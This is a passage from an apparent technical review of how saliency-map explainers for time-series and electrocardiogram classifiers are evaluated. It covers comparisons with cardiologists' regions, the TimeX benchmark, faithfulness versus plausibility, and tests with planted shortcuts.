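dCAM's emphasis on the hips could even be correct for the network that it explains, a version of ResNet with 79% accuracy. A hip channel alone gives 36% to 39% accuracy, when guessing among four classes would give about 25%, so the hips do carry some information. They may also help in combination. The height of an elbow in a video frame depends on how tall the person is and where they stand, and a network could correct for this by comparing the elbow with the hip. The hips would then act partly as a suppressor, like the noise-only channel in Wilming and colleagues' work. Nobody has tested this on the military press, but it means that a low match with the experts is not enough to call dCAM's map unfaithful.

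#### Retraining on the marked channels

Later work from the same group tests channel rankings without an expert. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses saliency maps to decide which data to keep. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim train a fast classifier, explain its decisions on a sample of the training recordings, and average each map over time to get one weight per channel.

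They then combine the recordings in two ways. One averages a channel's weights and then takes the absolute value, so a channel that counts for a class in some recordings and against it in others scores low. The other takes absolute values before averaging, so any channel with large weights scores high. They cut each ranking where the scores level off and keep only the channels that survive both cuts. Finally, they train other classifiers on the reduced data and measure their accuracy.

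On synthetic data with several channels, the method kept only channels with planted information. Its version for single-channel data kept more than 90% of the planted time points, while the competing methods kept at most 33%. On real data, the method removed 80% to 90% of the values, and accuracy stayed close to that of classifiers trained on all the values.

The same test could decide between the explainers on the military press. SHAP's four highest-ranked channels are the elbows and wrists, which the experts consider sufficient, while dCAM's are the hips and wrists. A researcher could train a new classifier on each set and compare the accuracies. If the elbows and wrists gave clearly higher accuracy, that would be evidence that SHAP and the experts had identified the more informative channels. It would not show that dCAM had wrongly explained the network it was applied to, because a classifier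 trained on four channels is different from one trained on all eight.

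## Checks against cardiologists' regions on electrocardiograms

Medical guidelines describe which part of the heartbeat shows signs of a disease, so researchers can check saliency maps for electrocardiograms against expert knowledge that was developed independently of the maps. They have compared maps with regions based on these guidelines, experts' marks on individual recordings, and waves that software located automatically.

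A heartbeat starts with the P wave, when an electrical signal spreads through the heart's upper chambers. The signal then reaches the much larger lower chambers and produces the QRS complex, whose highest point, the R peak, is usually by far the tallest in the recording. The T wave appears as the lower chambers recover. The PR interval measures how long the signal takes to pass from the upper chambers to the lower ones. Some diseases show in the tallest part of the curve, which is the only part many explainers handle well, and others show where the curve is nearly flat, as in the ST segment between the QRS complex and the T wave.

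### Thirteen explainers and four conditions

Gumpfer and colleagues used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second electrocardiograms with 12 leads each. They trained a separate neural network to detect each of four conditions. Atrioventricular block lengthens the PR interval beyond 200 milliseconds, and ischemia raises or lowers the ST segment. Right and left bundle branch block delay the signal on one side of the heart, which widens the QRS complex and changes its shape. Given one patient with the condition and one without, the networks ranked the patient with the condition higher 93% to 99% of the time.

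Two cardiologists defined the regions as fixed intervals of a standard heartbeat. Gumpfer and colleagues then cut two heartbeats from each test recording in which a network had correctly detected the disease, and rescaled each heartbeat to 500 time steps. They scored each explainer by normalised coverage, which is 0% for random weights and 100% for a map with all its positive weight inside the region.

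Of the 13 explainers, Gradient uses the plain gradient, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the recording, and VarGrad takes its variance over such copies. Two others multiply a gradient by the signal. Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and DeepSHAP compare the recording with a baseline. LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are two rules for layer-wise relevance propagation. The last three are SIGN variants, which multiply by the sign of the signal (+1 or −1) instead of its value. The last column of the table gives the average rank correlation between the size of a weight and the size of the signal at the same point.

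| Explainer | Atrioventricular block | Ischemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block | Correlation with signal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% | 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad × SIGN | 37.7% | 22.9% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 0.03 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% | 0.08 |
| Gradient × Input | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 0.57 |
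| SmoothGrad | 31.0% | −2.9% | 12.3% | 27.8% | 0.02 |
| GradSHAP | 32.6% | −5.5% | 80.9% | 75.8% | 0.33 |
| LRP-αβ | 60.8% | −6.9% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 0.43 |
| Gradient | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% | 0.07 |
| VarGrad | 65.8% | 0.9% | −11.2% | 6.0% | −0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad × Input | −7.6% | −33.4% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 0.65 |
| DeepSHAP | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% | 0.32 |
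| LRP-ε | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% | 0.67 |
| The recording itself | −33.1% | −4.8% | 42.3% | 21.5% | 1.00 |

Nine of the 13 explainers fall below chance on at least one condition, and for eight of them that condition is ischemia. The starkest contrast is between LRP-ε and its SIGN variant. For the same network and recordings, before normalisation, LRP-ε put 4.6% of its weight on the ST segment and the SIGN variant put 63.8% there. Random weights put 38.1% on that segment.

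The three explainers with the highest scores on right bundle branch block (LRP-ε, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP) score below chance on ischemia. A study of bundle branch blocks alone would have led readers to choose the explainers that do worst on the ST segment. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore rank explainers by their worst condition, reasoning that a hospital picks an explainer once and then uses it for every disease.

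The team invented the SIGN variants, as it discloses in the paper, and these variants take the first three places. All 13 explainers went through the same published code. Resampling the test recordings gives a 95% interval of 40.0% to 43.1% for the worst score of LRP-ε with SIGN, against 21.6% to 24.2% for SmoothGrad × SIGN, so its lead is too large to come from the choice of recordings. But the intervals leave out variation between networks. There is only one network per condition, all four networks share one design, and a retrained network might rely on other parts of the heartbeat.

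#### How much depends on the boundaries

The annotated regions may be wider than the segments they are named after. Random weights should cover a region in proportion to its length, and they covered 34.0% for the PR interval, 31.9% for the QRS complex and 38.1% for the ST segment. These shares add up to 104% of the heartbeat, although the three stretches should not overlap and the T wave lies outside all of them. The other possible explanation is that something made the random weights uneven. If the regions are wider, an explainer gets some credit for weight just outside the diagnostic segment.

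Stretching every heartbeat to the same length also makes fixed regions less accurate, because the same wave takes up a different share of the beat at different heart rates. A QRS complex of 120 milliseconds fills 60 of the 500 time steps at 60 beats a minute, but 100 steps at 100 beats a minute.

Gumpfer and colleagues tested how sensitive the results were to the region boundaries. Moving the boundaries by 10 steps changed little, but when they widened the regions by 20 steps, several explainers appeared to find ischemia only because the ST region now extended back into the QRS complex. A 20-step margin is only 4% of a heartbeat, so even slightly loose regions can hide an explainer's failure.

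The region for atrioventricular block has a different weakness. The disease shows as a long delay between the P wave and the start of the QRS complex, and a network can measure that delay only if it locates both ends. The region includes the P wave but stops where the QRS complex starts. Some weight on the QRS complex could therefore accurately reflect how the network measures the delay, yet it counts against the map.

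### Why tall waves attract weight

Gumpfer and colleagues attribute much of the failure to amplitude bias, an explainer's tendency to give more weight to points where the signal is large. For some explainers, the bias follows directly from the formula. Suppose a linear network's output rises by 0.2 for each millivolt at the R peak and by 1.0 for each millivolt at a point in the ST segment. In one patient, the R peak is 1.5 millivolts high and the ST point is raised by 0.2 millivolts.

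| Method | Weight at the R peak | Weight at the ST point |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, healthy heartbeat as baseline | 0.2 × (1.5 − 1.5) = 0 | 1.0 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.20 |

The network is five times as sensitive to the ST point as to the R peak, but the R peak gets more weight once the calculation includes the signal's size. This isn't quite an error, because the R peak does add more to this network's output than the ST point when both are compared with a flat line. But a healthy heartbeat has an R peak too, and cardiologists look for differences from a healthy heartbeat, not from a flat line. The last row of the table comes closer to measuring those differences.

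Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) built such a baseline in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and used a network that recognised the activity from the electrocardiogram with 98.5% accuracy. For Integrated Gradients, they used a recording of the person sitting as the baseline. They shifted it to line up as closely as possible with the recording to be explained, because misaligned R peaks would produce large differences unrelated to the activity. They divided each heartbeat into four equal parts. The parts around the T and P waves almost always got more weight than the two parts that share the QRS complex.

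This is the opposite of what amplitude bias would produce, and it shows how much the results of Integrated Gradients can depend on its settings. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the task also changed. Getnet and colleagues point out that exercise alters the T and P waves much more than the QRS complex, so the network's use of those waves may have been justified. Running both baselines on one of Gumpfer and colleagues' ischemia networks would show how much of the −14.6% comes from comparing patients' electrocardiograms with a flat line.

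Signal size can't fully explain the results on ischemia either. The recording itself, used as a map, put 35.1% of its weight in the ST region, slightly less than chance. LRP-ε put 4.6% there, far less than this copy of the signal. DeepSHAP had a correlation of 0.31 with signal size and a score of −37.7%, while Gradient × Input had a correlation of 0.65 and stayed above chance. Across the 13 explainers, the rank correlation between following the signal and finding the ST segment works out to a moderate −0.54. Gumpfer and colleagues suspect that subtracting a baseline does more damage than multiplying by the signal.

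Part of the SIGN variants' advantage comes from the scoring rule. At each point, Gradient and Gradient × SIGN assign weights of the same size that can differ only in sign. Gradient × SIGN put 52.2% of its weight on the ST segment, compared with 32.8% for Gradient, because coverage counts only positive weights. For example, if ischemia has pushed the ST segment below zero and lowering it further would increase the network's confidence in the disease, the gradient there is negative and isn't counted. Multiplying it by the sign of the signal, which is also negative, makes it positive, so it counts. With absolute weights, the two explainers would have had equal scores on every condition. The sign correction is sensible for showing support for a diagnosis, but it doesn't remove amplitude bias in this pair, because neither map has any.

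### Twenty recordings marked by two experts

Dobiczek and colleagues asked experts to mark individual recordings. They wanted to know whether saliency maps become more useful on CineECG, a method that uses the 12 leads to reconstruct the electrical signal's path through a three-dimensional model of the heart. They trained one network on 12-lead recordings and another on the reconstructed paths, using 8,000 PTB-XL recordings, half of them normal. The 12-lead network distinguished normal from abnormal recordings with 83% accuracy, and the CineECG network with 79%.

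Two experts marked the important segments in 20 further recordings, ten normal and ten abnormal, without seeing the diagnoses or the networks' predictions. Each recording covered 400 milliseconds, from the start of the QRS complex through the T wave.

To project a 12-lead map onto the heart model, Dobiczek and colleagues added up the weights of all 12 leads at each moment and coloured the path by the total. The table gives the best result for each kind of map, with 95% intervals for the Dice score. Integrated Gradients produced the best result for every kind.

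| Map | Compared with the experts' marks on | Dice | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 12-lead network | The 12 leads | 0.47 (0.44–0.52) | 0.18 |
| From the 12-lead network, projected | The CineECG path | 0.56 (0.51–0.62) | 0.22 |
| From the CineECG network | The CineECG path | 0.49 (0.43–0.56) | 0.03 |

Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that the projection improves the match with the experts. But the experts marked the leads and the path separately, so the scores of 0.47 and 0.56 were measured against different regions. A map that marks everything gets a Dice score of 0.47 if the experts' region covers 31% of the signal and 0.56 if it covers 39%. If the experts marked somewhat longer stretches on the path than on the leads, that alone could produce the difference.

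The second and third rows of the table share the same regions, so comparing them is fairer. Their intervals overlap, and the maps come from different networks, one of them less accurate. The projection may still help because it adds up the leads, which has little to do with three dimensions. In one recording, weights in two leads collapsed at about 50 milliseconds, where the signal crossed zero. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients multiplies by the signal, so it must give a weight of zero there whatever the gradient is. Dobiczek and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to vanishing gradients. The leads cross zero at different moments, so adding them up fills the gaps. Adding up the leads without the heart model would have tested this explanation.

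#### A good overlap with no correlation

Some maps had a respectable Dice score but almost no rank correlation with the experts' marks. The map from the CineECG network, for example, had a Dice score of 0.49 and a correlation of 0.03. Kernel SHAP and LIME had correlations of 0.01 or less on both kinds of signal, but their Dice scores reached 0.46 on the path and 0.42 on the leads.

Tuning the threshold can produce this combination from noise. If the experts marked 30% of the signal, a map of random numbers has a correlation of about zero with their marks, but a threshold low enough to mark everything gives it a Dice score of 0.46. Dobiczek and colleagues tuned their settings on the same 20 recordings they scored, so every Dice score in the table is inflated to an unknown degree. The correlations are more trustworthy because they need no threshold, but even the highest, 0.22, is weak.

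Kernel SHAP and LIME also had little chance to do better. At PTB-XL's 500 readings a second, 400 milliseconds of 12 leads make 2,400 values, each of which needs a weight. Kernel SHAP estimated all these weights from only 100 runs of the network, and LIME from 500, so the weights are bound to be mostly noise. Dobiczek and colleagues call both methods inadequate for electrocardiograms, but their experiment shows this only for these numbers of runs.

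#### What twenty recordings can support

The study does not report how well the two experts agreed or how it combined their marks, so it is unclear whether a Dice score of 0.56 is close to what a second expert would reach or far below it. Agreement could well be low on normal recordings, since an expert confirms a normal heartbeat by looking over all of it and has no obvious segment to mark. The projected maps scored 0.53 on normal recordings and 0.59 on abnormal ones.

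Dobiczek and colleagues report that the projected maps matched the experts better when the network's prediction differed from the diagnosis (0.57) than when the two agreed (0.50), and they suggest using the maps to debug a failing network. But for the overall average to be 0.56, the prediction must have differed from the diagnosis in about 17 of the 20 recordings, and the averages for rank correlation imply nearly the same split. That would be strange for a network with 83% accuracy. The split would make more sense if the paper had swapped the two labels, in which case the maps matched the experts better when the prediction agreed with the diagnosis, which is not surprising. Either way, one of the two averages comes from about three recordings, so the comparison is fragile.

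### Integrated Gradients in the two studies

Integrated Gradients was the best of the four explainers Dobiczek and colleagues tested, but it scored below chance on two of four conditions in Gumpfer and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because the best of four explainers can still score below chance, and Dobiczek and colleagues did not measure the chance level. Two of the other three explainers, Kernel SHAP and LIME, were also badly underpowered. The third, GradientSHAP, matched Integrated Gradients on the 12 leads with a Dice score of 0.47, and did better on average in Gumpfer and colleagues' study, at 45.9% against 35.6%.

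Differences between the recordings favour an explainer that highlights tall waves. The 400-millisecond window starts at the QRS complex, so it contains no PR interval, and the failure on atrioventricular block could not occur. The experts could also mark whatever they found important, which in many heartbeats includes the QRS complex. Gumpfer and colleagues tested ischemia separately, where only the low ST segment counts. Dobiczek and colleagues averaged over all kinds of recordings, so a failure on a few ischemia patients would hardly change the average. They did notice the bias in the recording with the zero crossings, where the map found the early part of the heartbeat but most of the T wave stayed below the threshold.

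The two teams may in effect have tested different methods. Dobiczek and colleagues averaged Integrated Gradients over 40 copies of each recording with added noise, and for the 12 leads they got the best match from absolute weights. Gumpfer and colleagues kept only positive weights. Peter and colleagues compared two software libraries and found that their maps for the same network hardly correlated, so such details can matter as much as the choice of explainer.

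### The TimeX benchmark

Researchers usually evaluate new explainers with a different electrocardiogram test, which Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*. The paper also presented the explainer TimeX, which trains a second network to imitate the original network's internal behaviour from only part of each recording. That part serves as the explanation.

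The data come from the MIT-BIH collection, which holds recordings from 47 people. Queen and colleagues cut them into 92,511 one-second windows of 360 readings each. They kept the labels for normal heartbeats and for left and right bundle branch block because cardiologists are known to diagnose both blocks from the QRS complex. They then used the QRS complex as the correct answer. A program called NeuroKit located it in each window, rather than a person marking it by hand. They scored only abnormal heartbeats, since a heartbeat is normal because something is absent, and an absence is hard to locate.

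The benchmark uses three scores. AUPRC, also called AUC-PR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. AUP and AUR are precision and recall averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added results for TimeX++, the successor to TimeX. TimeX++ generates a realistic recording around the part it keeps, instead of blanking out the rest, so that the classifier isn't given an unfamiliar input.

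| Explainer | AUPRC | AUP | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.305 | 0.443 | 0.347 |
| SGT + Grad | 0.314 | 0.424 | 0.264 |
| Dynamask | 0.328 | 0.525 | 0.108 |
| CoRTX | 0.374 | 0.497 | 0.303 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.418 | 0.595 | 0.320 |
| TimeX | 0.472 | 0.566 | 0.446 |
| TimeX++ | 0.660 | 0.726 | 0.460 |

TimeX++ improves on TimeX's AUPRC by 40%. Zheng and colleagues probably reused the 2023 scores for the six older methods without rerunning the explainers, since the scores they report match to three decimal places.

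Neither table includes a random explanation. A bundle branch block usually widens the QRS complex to more than 120 milliseconds, and a one-second window holds one or two complexes, often one, so the region covers very roughly 12% to 20% of the window. Random weights would have an AUPRC and an AUP in about that range, well below every explainer here. But if the weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, their AUR would be 0.50, higher than that of any explainer in the table, because the share of the region they mark would fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises. In a test by Queen and colleagues, a weakened version of TimeX had the highest AUR of all the versions, 0.55, but an AUPRC of only 0.16, about what random weights would get. AUR on its own is therefore almost useless as a measure of quality.

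The benchmark's larger weakness is its choice of diseases. It includes only the two conditions on which Gumpfer and colleagues found nearly every explainer above chance, and on which a map copied from the recording also beats random weights. Integrated Gradients came second to TimeX on AUPRC in 2023 and had the highest AUP. An explainer could rise in this ranking by getting better at finding tall waves, and its scores would not reveal a failure on the ST segment. A row for the recording itself would be easy to add and would show how far signal size can account for each score.

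Later explainers have kept using it. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented *ShapeX*, which learns short characteristic shapes, uses them to cut a recording into segments, and calculates a Shapley value for each segment as a whole. They report better results than earlier explainers on synthetic and real data. In *CoLaX*, published in November 2026, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues extend the idea and report the highest AUPRC on the electrocardiograms.

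Both methods give every point in a segment the same weight, and TimeX and TimeX++ penalise jumps between neighbouring weights during training. The resulting smooth maps suit a test whose correct answer is an unbroken stretch of the signal. A map scores well if its segment fits the QRS complex, even if the network needs only one edge of it. Part of the improvement since 2023 may therefore come from producing maps of the expected shape.

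The benchmark is a particularly poor test of *CoLaX*. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for patterns whose meaning depends on the rest of the recording, such as a spike that is normal during exercise but alarming at rest. On synthetic data with such patterns, its AUPRC was on average 30% higher than the strongest competitor's. In the electrocardiogram benchmark, the right answer is the QRS complex regardless of what surrounds it, so a high score isn't evidence that the method uses context correctly.

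## What agreement with an expert shows about an explanation

Suppose a saliency map for an ischemia network puts most of its weight on the ST segment, where a cardiologist would look. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognises ischemia as a cardiologist does. That conclusion depends on three links:

- the expert is right about the data, so the region they name really does differ between the classes;
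- the model uses what the expert uses;
- the explainer reports what the model uses.

A single broken link usually results in a low score, but the broken link cannot be identified from the score alone. Two broken links can cancel each other out and result in a high score.

### How two errors can look like agreement

The second link could easily break on the PTB-XL electrocardiograms. In *PhysioTRACE* (2026), Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues examined recordings from the two most common devices at one site. Normal recordings made up 82% of one device's total and 29% of the other's. If both devices had made the same number of recordings, a program that recognised only the device could correctly classify 76.5% of them as normal or abnormal.

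Suppose a network was trained to detect ischemia on similar data, and most of the ischemia recordings came from one device that leaves faint noise before the P wave. The cardiologist marks the ST segment. The table gives the main combinations for a network that classifies these recordings accurately.

| Where the disease shows | What the network uses | What the explainer marks | Match with the cardiologist | Broken links |
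|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST segment | ST segment | ST segment | High | None |
| ST segment | ST segment | R peak | Low | Explainer |
| ST segment | Device noise | Device noise | Low | Model |
| ST segment | Device noise | R peak | Low | Model and explainer |
| ST segment | Device noise | ST segment | High | Model and explainer |
| T wave only | T wave | T wave | Low | Expert and model |
| T wave only | T wave | ST segment | High | All three |

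The fifth row is the most dangerous case. The network relies on signs of which device made the recording, but the explainer happens to favour flat stretches after tall waves. Cardiologists would therefore accept the resulting map, and the hospital would discover the problem only when it replaced its machines.

The last two rows show that an expert's mistake usually breaks the second link as well, because an accurate network is unlikely to use a region that carries no information. The exception is a mistake that affected the training labels. If cardiologists diagnosed the training patients from the ST segment, the network will learn to use the ST segment even where they misdiagnosed people, and a faithful map will match the region they marked.

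A network can also rely on the correct region for the wrong reason. An electrocardiograph's low-frequency filter can raise or lower the ST segment, so a network could use that segment to recognise the device. A faithful map would then mark the ST segment, and no score based on regions could reveal the problem. A clinical review, *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, warns that a highlighted segment doesn't prove that an algorithm's output is based on the physiology of the heart.

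A match is stronger evidence that the network uses the expert's region if the explainer rarely marks that region for networks that don't use it. Suppose we think it equally likely that the network uses the ST segment or the noise. If the explainer marks the ST segment in 90% of networks that use it and 10% of networks that don't, a match raises the probability that the network uses it from 50% to 90%. If the explainer also marks it in 80% of networks that don't use it, a match raises the probability only to 53%. We can't measure how often this happens by comparing maps with an expert's region, because nobody knows which networks use the noise instead.

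### Why plausibility can favour the wrong explainer

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use people's judgments of an explanation or correct answers supplied by people. They reason that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They add that an explainer also has to work when the model's prediction is wrong, and an expert's answer describes what the model should have done. By this standard, an explanation's overlap with a region marked by an expert measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

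They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation given with it. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same concern about medicine.

Choosing explainers by plausibility makes this case more likely. If eight of ten ischemia networks use the ST segment and two use device noise, a faithful explainer marks the ST segment for the eight and the noise for the two. An explainer that always marks the ST segment agrees with cardiologists on all ten, so it would be chosen over the faithful one, although it is wrong about the two networks for which a hospital most needs an explanation.

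*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the problem to prior knowledge being independent of the model. The region an expert marks stays the same when one network replaces another, so it contains no information about what either network does.

Better decisions by people who see the explanations are only weak evidence that the explanations reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted and would make better decisions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

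Other researchers still want explanations to be plausible. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes plausibility among its criteria because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. This view is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's argument as long as nobody treats plausibility as a substitute for faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether an explainer is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input, rather than demanding perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. For electrocardiograms, this standard could mean trusting a method on bundle branch blocks but not on ischemia.

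### What a fixed model can and cannot settle

Gumpfer and colleagues accept that their comparison with guidelines measures plausibility, but they have a good argument that it is still informative. They applied all their explainers to the same ischemia network and the same recordings. LRP-ε placed 4.6% of its weight on the ST segment and its SIGN variant placed 63.8%, so the difference must come from the explainers.

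If both maps are meant to show where the network's evidence for ischemia is, at least one is badly wrong. We can conclude this without knowing what the network uses, so the argument is more robust than an appeal to the cardiologists' authority. It does assume that the two explainers measure the same thing, because a map of the output's sensitivity and a map of differences from a flat line can both be correct and still differ widely.

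The argument also doesn't show which explainer is better. To prefer the SIGN variant, we must also assume that the network uses the ST segment. Gumpfer and colleagues give three reasons for this assumption: the networks are highly accurate, the analysis covers only correctly detected cases, and networks of the same design concentrated relevance on the leads that guidelines prescribe in an earlier study.

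This support is weaker than it looks. The network's accuracy on PTB-XL could come partly from recognising the device, which would also let it detect many cases correctly. The earlier study measured relevance with an explainer, so its support for the second link depends on the third.

How the maps change between conditions is better evidence. The SIGN variants put more weight on the PR interval for atrioventricular block and on the ST segment for ischemia. An explainer with a fixed preference for one part of the heartbeat could not produce this shift. But the two networks were run on different patients, so an explainer that reacts to any unusual-looking stretch of signal could produce it. Running both networks on the same recordings, from patients who have both conditions, would show whether the shift depends on the network or only on the signal.

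#### When every explainer agrees

Gumpfer and colleagues concede that when all the explainers agree on a region outside the guideline, their method can't show whether the network has learned a shortcut or the explainers share a bias.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show how strong a shared bias can be. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a faint watermark over part of the image. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC, the share of dog–cat pairs ranked correctly, was 0.92 on pictures watermarked in the same proportions but 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished the classes.

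All five explainers tested, including Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, marked the watermark as important for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance they gave that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the class in training accounted for at most 3%. An earlier study had presented a map highlighting a photographer's watermark as evidence of a shortcut, but these explainers would have highlighted the watermark with or without the shortcut.

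Some of the marks may still have been faithful. The networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one (an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark did affect them. But the effect was far smaller than it appeared from the maps, even though all the explainers agreed.

### Testing the links separately

#### Overwriting points

A perturbation test that overwrites the points a map marks checks whether the map shows what the model uses. The tester can instead overwrite the region the expert marked, which checks whether the model uses what the expert uses and needs no explainer. For example, if flattening the ST segment doesn't change an ischemia network's output, a map that marks that segment is probably wrong.

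The main difficulty is choosing the replacement values. Baer and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers tried 16 ways of overwriting data points. On most datasets, none of them changed the predicted class of more than 60% of the recordings. Flattening the ST segment could even increase a network's confidence if the network associates flat signals with ischemia.

Baer and colleagues propose scoring each class separately and subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores differ. If an explainer scores 1 on one class and 0 on the other, the average is 0.5. The full penalty is half the difference, also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. This shows that the result is uneven, but not whether the maps or the replacement values caused it. For the ischemia network, a tester should therefore include ST segments from healthy patients among the replacements.

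#### Randomising the weights

A faithful saliency map should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the maps before and after. Maps made with plain gradients changed, but those made with guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive signals, stayed the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

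The same test can show whether agreement with an expert depends on the model at all. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied it to a network with an AUROC of 0.98 and compared the saliency maps with boxes drawn around the abnormalities. The overlap fell sharply for Grad-CAM. It did not fall significantly for plain gradients, XRAI or a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, so any agreement between their maps and the boxes came mostly from the images.

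The result can depend on how the tester compares the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one explainer's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical proportions, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative weights have a high cosine similarity even if their peaks lie in different places. *Playing the network backward* (2026) adds that similarity can stay misleadingly high because a randomised network preserves some of the input's structure.

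Gumpfer and colleagues could run this test on the ischemia network with little extra work, by randomising its weights and recalculating the coverage. If the SIGN variant still put about 64% of its attribution on the ST segment, its good score would be a property of the method. A drop towards the chance level of 38% would show that the maps depend on what the network learned, but not that they describe it correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

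#### Training a model with a known shortcut

A researcher can recreate the dangerous row of the table by breaking the second link on purpose, then check whether the explainer shows the break. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a procedure in which the researcher adds an artificial signal to one class, trains a model on the contaminated data, and confirms that the model relies on the signal. The researcher then compares the model's explanation maps with the known answer, a map that marks only the signal.

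Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, did this with sensor data by adding a spike at the first time point of every training recording in one class and leaving the test recordings unchanged. On GunPoint, a ResNet's test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, so the network had clearly come to rely on the spike. The effect was clear in 24 of 40 datasets.

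The method for detecting the shortcut averaged the gradient at each time point over a class and calculated the share of the total that fell on the highest point. For the altered GunPoint class, this share rose from 4% to 22%. With an alarm threshold of 15%, the method found the altered class in 19 of the 24 datasets and raised no false alarms on the unaltered ones. The threshold is just above the highest score from unaltered data, 14.6%, so new datasets would probably produce some false alarms. The method missed the spike in the coffee spectra and in one of the three heart datasets.

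Ibarra and colleagues compared a network trained with spikes to one trained without them, but the recordings differed too. Clark and colleagues' result suggests a control, which is to run the network trained without spikes on recordings that contain them. This would show whether the gradients reflect reliance on the spike or just its presence. The second figure in the probability example above could come from this kind of control.

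*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted a subtler shortcut by adding coughs at random positions in recordings of happy speech. This raised a network's AUROC for happiness from 0.761 to 0.943, which confirms that the network used the coughs.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) added noise to the first second of one lead in PTB-XL recordings of patients with an enlarged left ventricle. They then grouped explanations from many recordings to look for unusual ones. This revealed the noise, but they warn that a dominant shortcut like this one may not stand out as unusual, because the network uses it so often. Sorting the explanations into the network's typical strategies worked better.

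A planted spike or burst of noise affects specific time points, whereas a device's filter may alter every time point slightly. An explainer that passes a test with planted spikes or noise could still fail to show the filter's effect.

#### Reversing a suspected shortcut

Mussabayeva and colleagues tested for the device shortcut in PTB-XL without using an explainer. They took large networks that other groups had trained on electrocardiograms, left them unchanged, and trained two simple classifiers on the output of each. One classifier learned from the original data and the other from data reweighted so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. They then reweighted the test recordings to either keep or reverse the original link between device and diagnosis.

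With a network called ECGFounder, reversing the link lowered the first classifier's AUROC by 0.023 more than the second's. With another network, CLEF-Small, the difference was 0.060. As expected, the difference was practically zero for a pair of devices with almost no natural link to the diagnosis.

The device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's output than from CLEF-Small's, although the classifier built on ECGFounder relied on it less. Finding traces of the device in a network's output is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses them. A classifier given only the patient's age and sex and the year of the recording was about as vulnerable as the one built on CLEF-Small, so part of the effect comes from differences between the patients each device recorded rather than from the hardware.

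This is the most direct check of the second link, but it works only if someone suspects the right shortcut and has a record of it. It also doesn't show where in the recording the shortcut is.

#### Removing a region and retraining

Training a new network on recordings without the region avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. If no new network can detect ischemia without the ST segment, the segment must contain necessary information, and the original network must have used it to be accurate. If a new network does well, the rest of the heartbeat contains enough evidence, but the original network may still have relied on the ST segment.

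Researchers also compare explainers by removing the points that each map ranks highest and retraining the network. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) found a flaw in a well-known comparison of this kind, which included both signed maps, which have negative weights, and maps with only positive weights. Removing the highest-weighted points of a signed map leaves the strongest evidence against the class in the recording. A new network can learn from that evidence, so the signed maps looked worse than they were.

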